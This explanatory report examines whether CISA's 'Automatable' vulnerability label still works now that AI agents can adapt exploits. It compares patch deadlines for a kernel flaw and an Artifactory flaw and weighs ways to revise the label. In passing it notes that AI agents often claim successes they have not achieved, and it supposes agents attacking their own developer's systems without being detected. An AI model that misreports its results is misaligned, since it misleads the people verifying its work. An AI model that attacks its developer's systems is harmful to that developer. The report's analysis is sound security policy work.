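| Computer | Automatable answer | Kernel flaw (total impact) | Artifactory flaw (partial impact) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publicly exposed | No | 30 August and triage | 10 September |
| Publicly exposed | Yes | 30 August and triage | 30 August |
| Not exposed | No | 10 September | 10 September |
| Not exposed | Yes | 30 August and triage | 10 September |

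For the Artifactory flaw, the answer matters on exposed servers, where a yes would have cut the time from 14 days to three. This flaw is also the harder of the two to label. If "automate" means running one fixed program, the required login and special set-up are good reasons to answer no. If it includes agents that adapt, the answer depends on how many servers have that set-up and how easily an agent could get a login, and the public record doesn't cover either.

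The label may also have been out of date. On 2 September, six days after the KEV listing, SOCRadar still showed CISA's answer for exploitation as "none", although the same page listed one public proof of concept. The mistake did not affect the deadline, because the directive relies only on whether a flaw is in KEV. But if nobody had corrected the exploitation answer, probably nobody had reconsidered the Automatable answer in light of OpenAI's account.

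Both flaws had low EPSS scores. The Artifactory flaw scored about 1% and had a medium CVSS score of 5.3. The kernel flaw had a high CVSS score of 7.8, but CIRCL gives its EPSS score at the end of November as 0.4%, lower than the scores of about three-quarters of all CVEs. The EPSS forecasts could still be right, because the sensors EPSS relies on would probably not detect agents attacking their own developer's systems.

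### If every answer became yes

If analysts decided that AI agents had made every flaw automatable, only eight of the 16 combinations in BOD 26-04 would still apply. Four of these set a deadline of three days, two allow 14 days and two allow 60. Agencies could no longer wait for the next upgrade, because the directive allows that in only two combinations, and both require that the flaw not be automatable.

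CISA tested the directive on one large agency's vulnerabilities, and more than 60% of them could wait for the next upgrade. If a similar agency had 500,000 vulnerabilities to fix, at least 300,000 would now be due within 60 days, or at least 5,000 a day. Some vulnerabilities with a 14-day deadline would also move to a three-day deadline, and the same staff would have to fix them.

If every flaw had the same answer, administrators would have extra work, and the question would no longer help them decide which flaws to patch first. Deadlines would depend only on exposure, KEV listing and technical impact. Administrators could get the same ranking by deleting the question and shortening the deadlines.

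AI agents don't justify going that far, because they do little to overcome unreachable systems and blocked channels. The kernel flaw would still be labeled "no" however good agents became at writing exploits. The labels that might change are those where the analyst answered "no" only because of weaponization or exploitation. Nobody outside CISA can count them, because Vulnrichment publishes the answer but not which step couldn't be automated.

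FedRAMP's rule for cloud providers comes closest to the thought experiment because it treats flaws as automatable by default. Providers can still show that a particular flaw is not automatable, so the question remains somewhat useful.

### Ways to revise the label

The easiest improvement would be to publish the step at which the analyst stopped. CERT/CC already tells analysts to go through the steps until one fails, so they would only have to record which one failed. Readers would then know to recheck a "no" based on weaponization whenever agents improved, whereas one based on reconnaissance could stand until someone found a chain. CVE records would help in the same way if they described login requirements, configurations and assumptions about exposure, as the CVE Program recommends.

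CISA already dates its labels and could review them regularly, but it would be more sensible to review a label after a specific event, such as a KEV listing or the appearance of a working exploit. This rule would have triggered a review of the Artifactory record. Regular reviews would take much longer. Tenable analysed more than 154,000 CVEs in Vulnrichment, of which roughly 77%, or about 119,000, appear to be labelled not automatable. Spending five minutes on each of these would take about 9,900 hours, or more than five years of one person's working time. CISA had also labelled fewer than half of all CVEs by June, so time spent on old labels would delay new ones.

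A more ambitious approach would replace the yes-or-no answer with a measurement. Testers could give an agent a working exploit, ask it to break into 20 differently configured copies of the program, and report how often it succeeded and what it spent. This would settle what "reliably" means for that flaw. If the agent succeeded on 14 of the 20, its measured success rate would be 70%, but with so few copies the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 46% to 88%.

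Measuring every flaw this way would be impractical. Setting up one vulnerable application for CVE-Bench typically took 5 to 24 hours, and at 200 new CVEs a day, even five hours each would require 125 people working full time. The results would go out of date with each new model, and they would cover only weaponization and exploitation. Publishing them could also help attackers, who could skip the flaws that the agent failed to exploit. A regulator who has to choose between three days and 14 would still need a cut-off, which would turn the measurement back into a yes or no.

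Benchmarking classes of vulnerability would take much less work than testing each flaw, since one set of tests could inform the labels of thousands of flaws. But a class average can be badly misleading. Liu and colleagues' best agent scored zero on SQL injection mostly because of set-up and login problems, so an analyst would have been seriously wrong to attribute that score to the flaws themselves. Class results are better used to decide which labels to review. For example, if agents begin to exploit most memory-corruption flaws in some kind of server software, analysts should review every "no" that rests on memory corruption in such software.

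Rapid7's *Modernizing Global Vulnerability Standards For The Age Of AI* (2026) suggests adding information to vulnerability records instead of changing existing answers. The security company, which presented its proposals at a White House consultation in June, wants the records to show when an AI system has demonstrated that a flaw is exploitable and someone has verified the result. It also wants them to include how a flaw could form part of a chain, and wants reports of flaws found by AI to cover whether attackers could reach those flaws. Rapid7 sells vulnerability management, so more detailed records would suit its business.

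Its proposal is still the best of these for flaws like the one in the Linux kernel. The record could keep the correct answer of "no" and add that AI agents had adapted an exploit in July 2026, starting from inside the machine. A company worried about mass attacks from the internet would look at the "no", while one that runs agents on its servers would look at the addition. Verification would be essential because agents often claim successes they have not achieved, and testers would have to limit the checks to the most important flaws.

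### Gazlay's case for waiting for proof

Jay Gazlay, CISA's acting associate director for vulnerability management, is wary of treating more flaws as urgent. According to MeriTalk, he told a conference on 28 October 2026 that he needs "to see proof" before he makes a policy decision or tells anyone to act. He said most vulnerabilities can be safely ignored, and urged agencies to concentrate on internet-facing systems and on flaws with demonstrated exploitation. He also said attackers are still getting into critical infrastructure with the tools they already know.

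The record of attacks so far supports him. Attackers are known to have exploited very few published flaws, and VulnCheck's records for the first half of 2026 show little sign of a surge. If AI mostly helps researchers report flaws that nobody will attack, changing thousands of labels to yes would waste the time that Gazlay wants agencies to save.

Gazlay's standard is stricter than the one for Automatable, which requires only a plausible sketch. He was speaking about vulnerability management in general and did not propose changing the label. The clearest proof is an attack, so if CISA's analysts required proof before answering yes, the label would be much less useful for a new flaw, and Inkwell's administrator would have had no warning on 21 March.

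Gazlay's own team showed a way around this difficulty. He said it had used a frontier AI model to turn a relatively minor denial-of-service flaw, which lets an attacker stop a program from working, into one that allows remote code execution. Suppose the flaw is on a public server, is not in KEV and requires no login. Rated as a denial-of-service flaw with partial impact and a no for Automatable, it would have to be patched within 60 days. Once the team had used the model to show that an attacker could take full control remotely, CISA's guidance would normally lead to a yes for Automatable, and the deadline would be three days.

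The demonstration proved that exploitation of the flaw could be automated, and the proof came from a test rather than an attack on a victim. It changed the answer by changing what the analysts knew about the flaw, and the definition of "automate" stayed the same.

CISA could not do this for every report it receives. Gazlay said that Gold Eagle, a platform for finding and fixing vulnerabilities in critical infrastructure, is preparing to handle hundreds of thousands of cases. According to MeriTalk, an AI system at the platform's front end sorts incoming reports and picks out those that need closer attention. If that system relies on how severe a flaw seems when it is reported, it could set aside the kind of minor flaw that Gazlay's team turned into a serious one.
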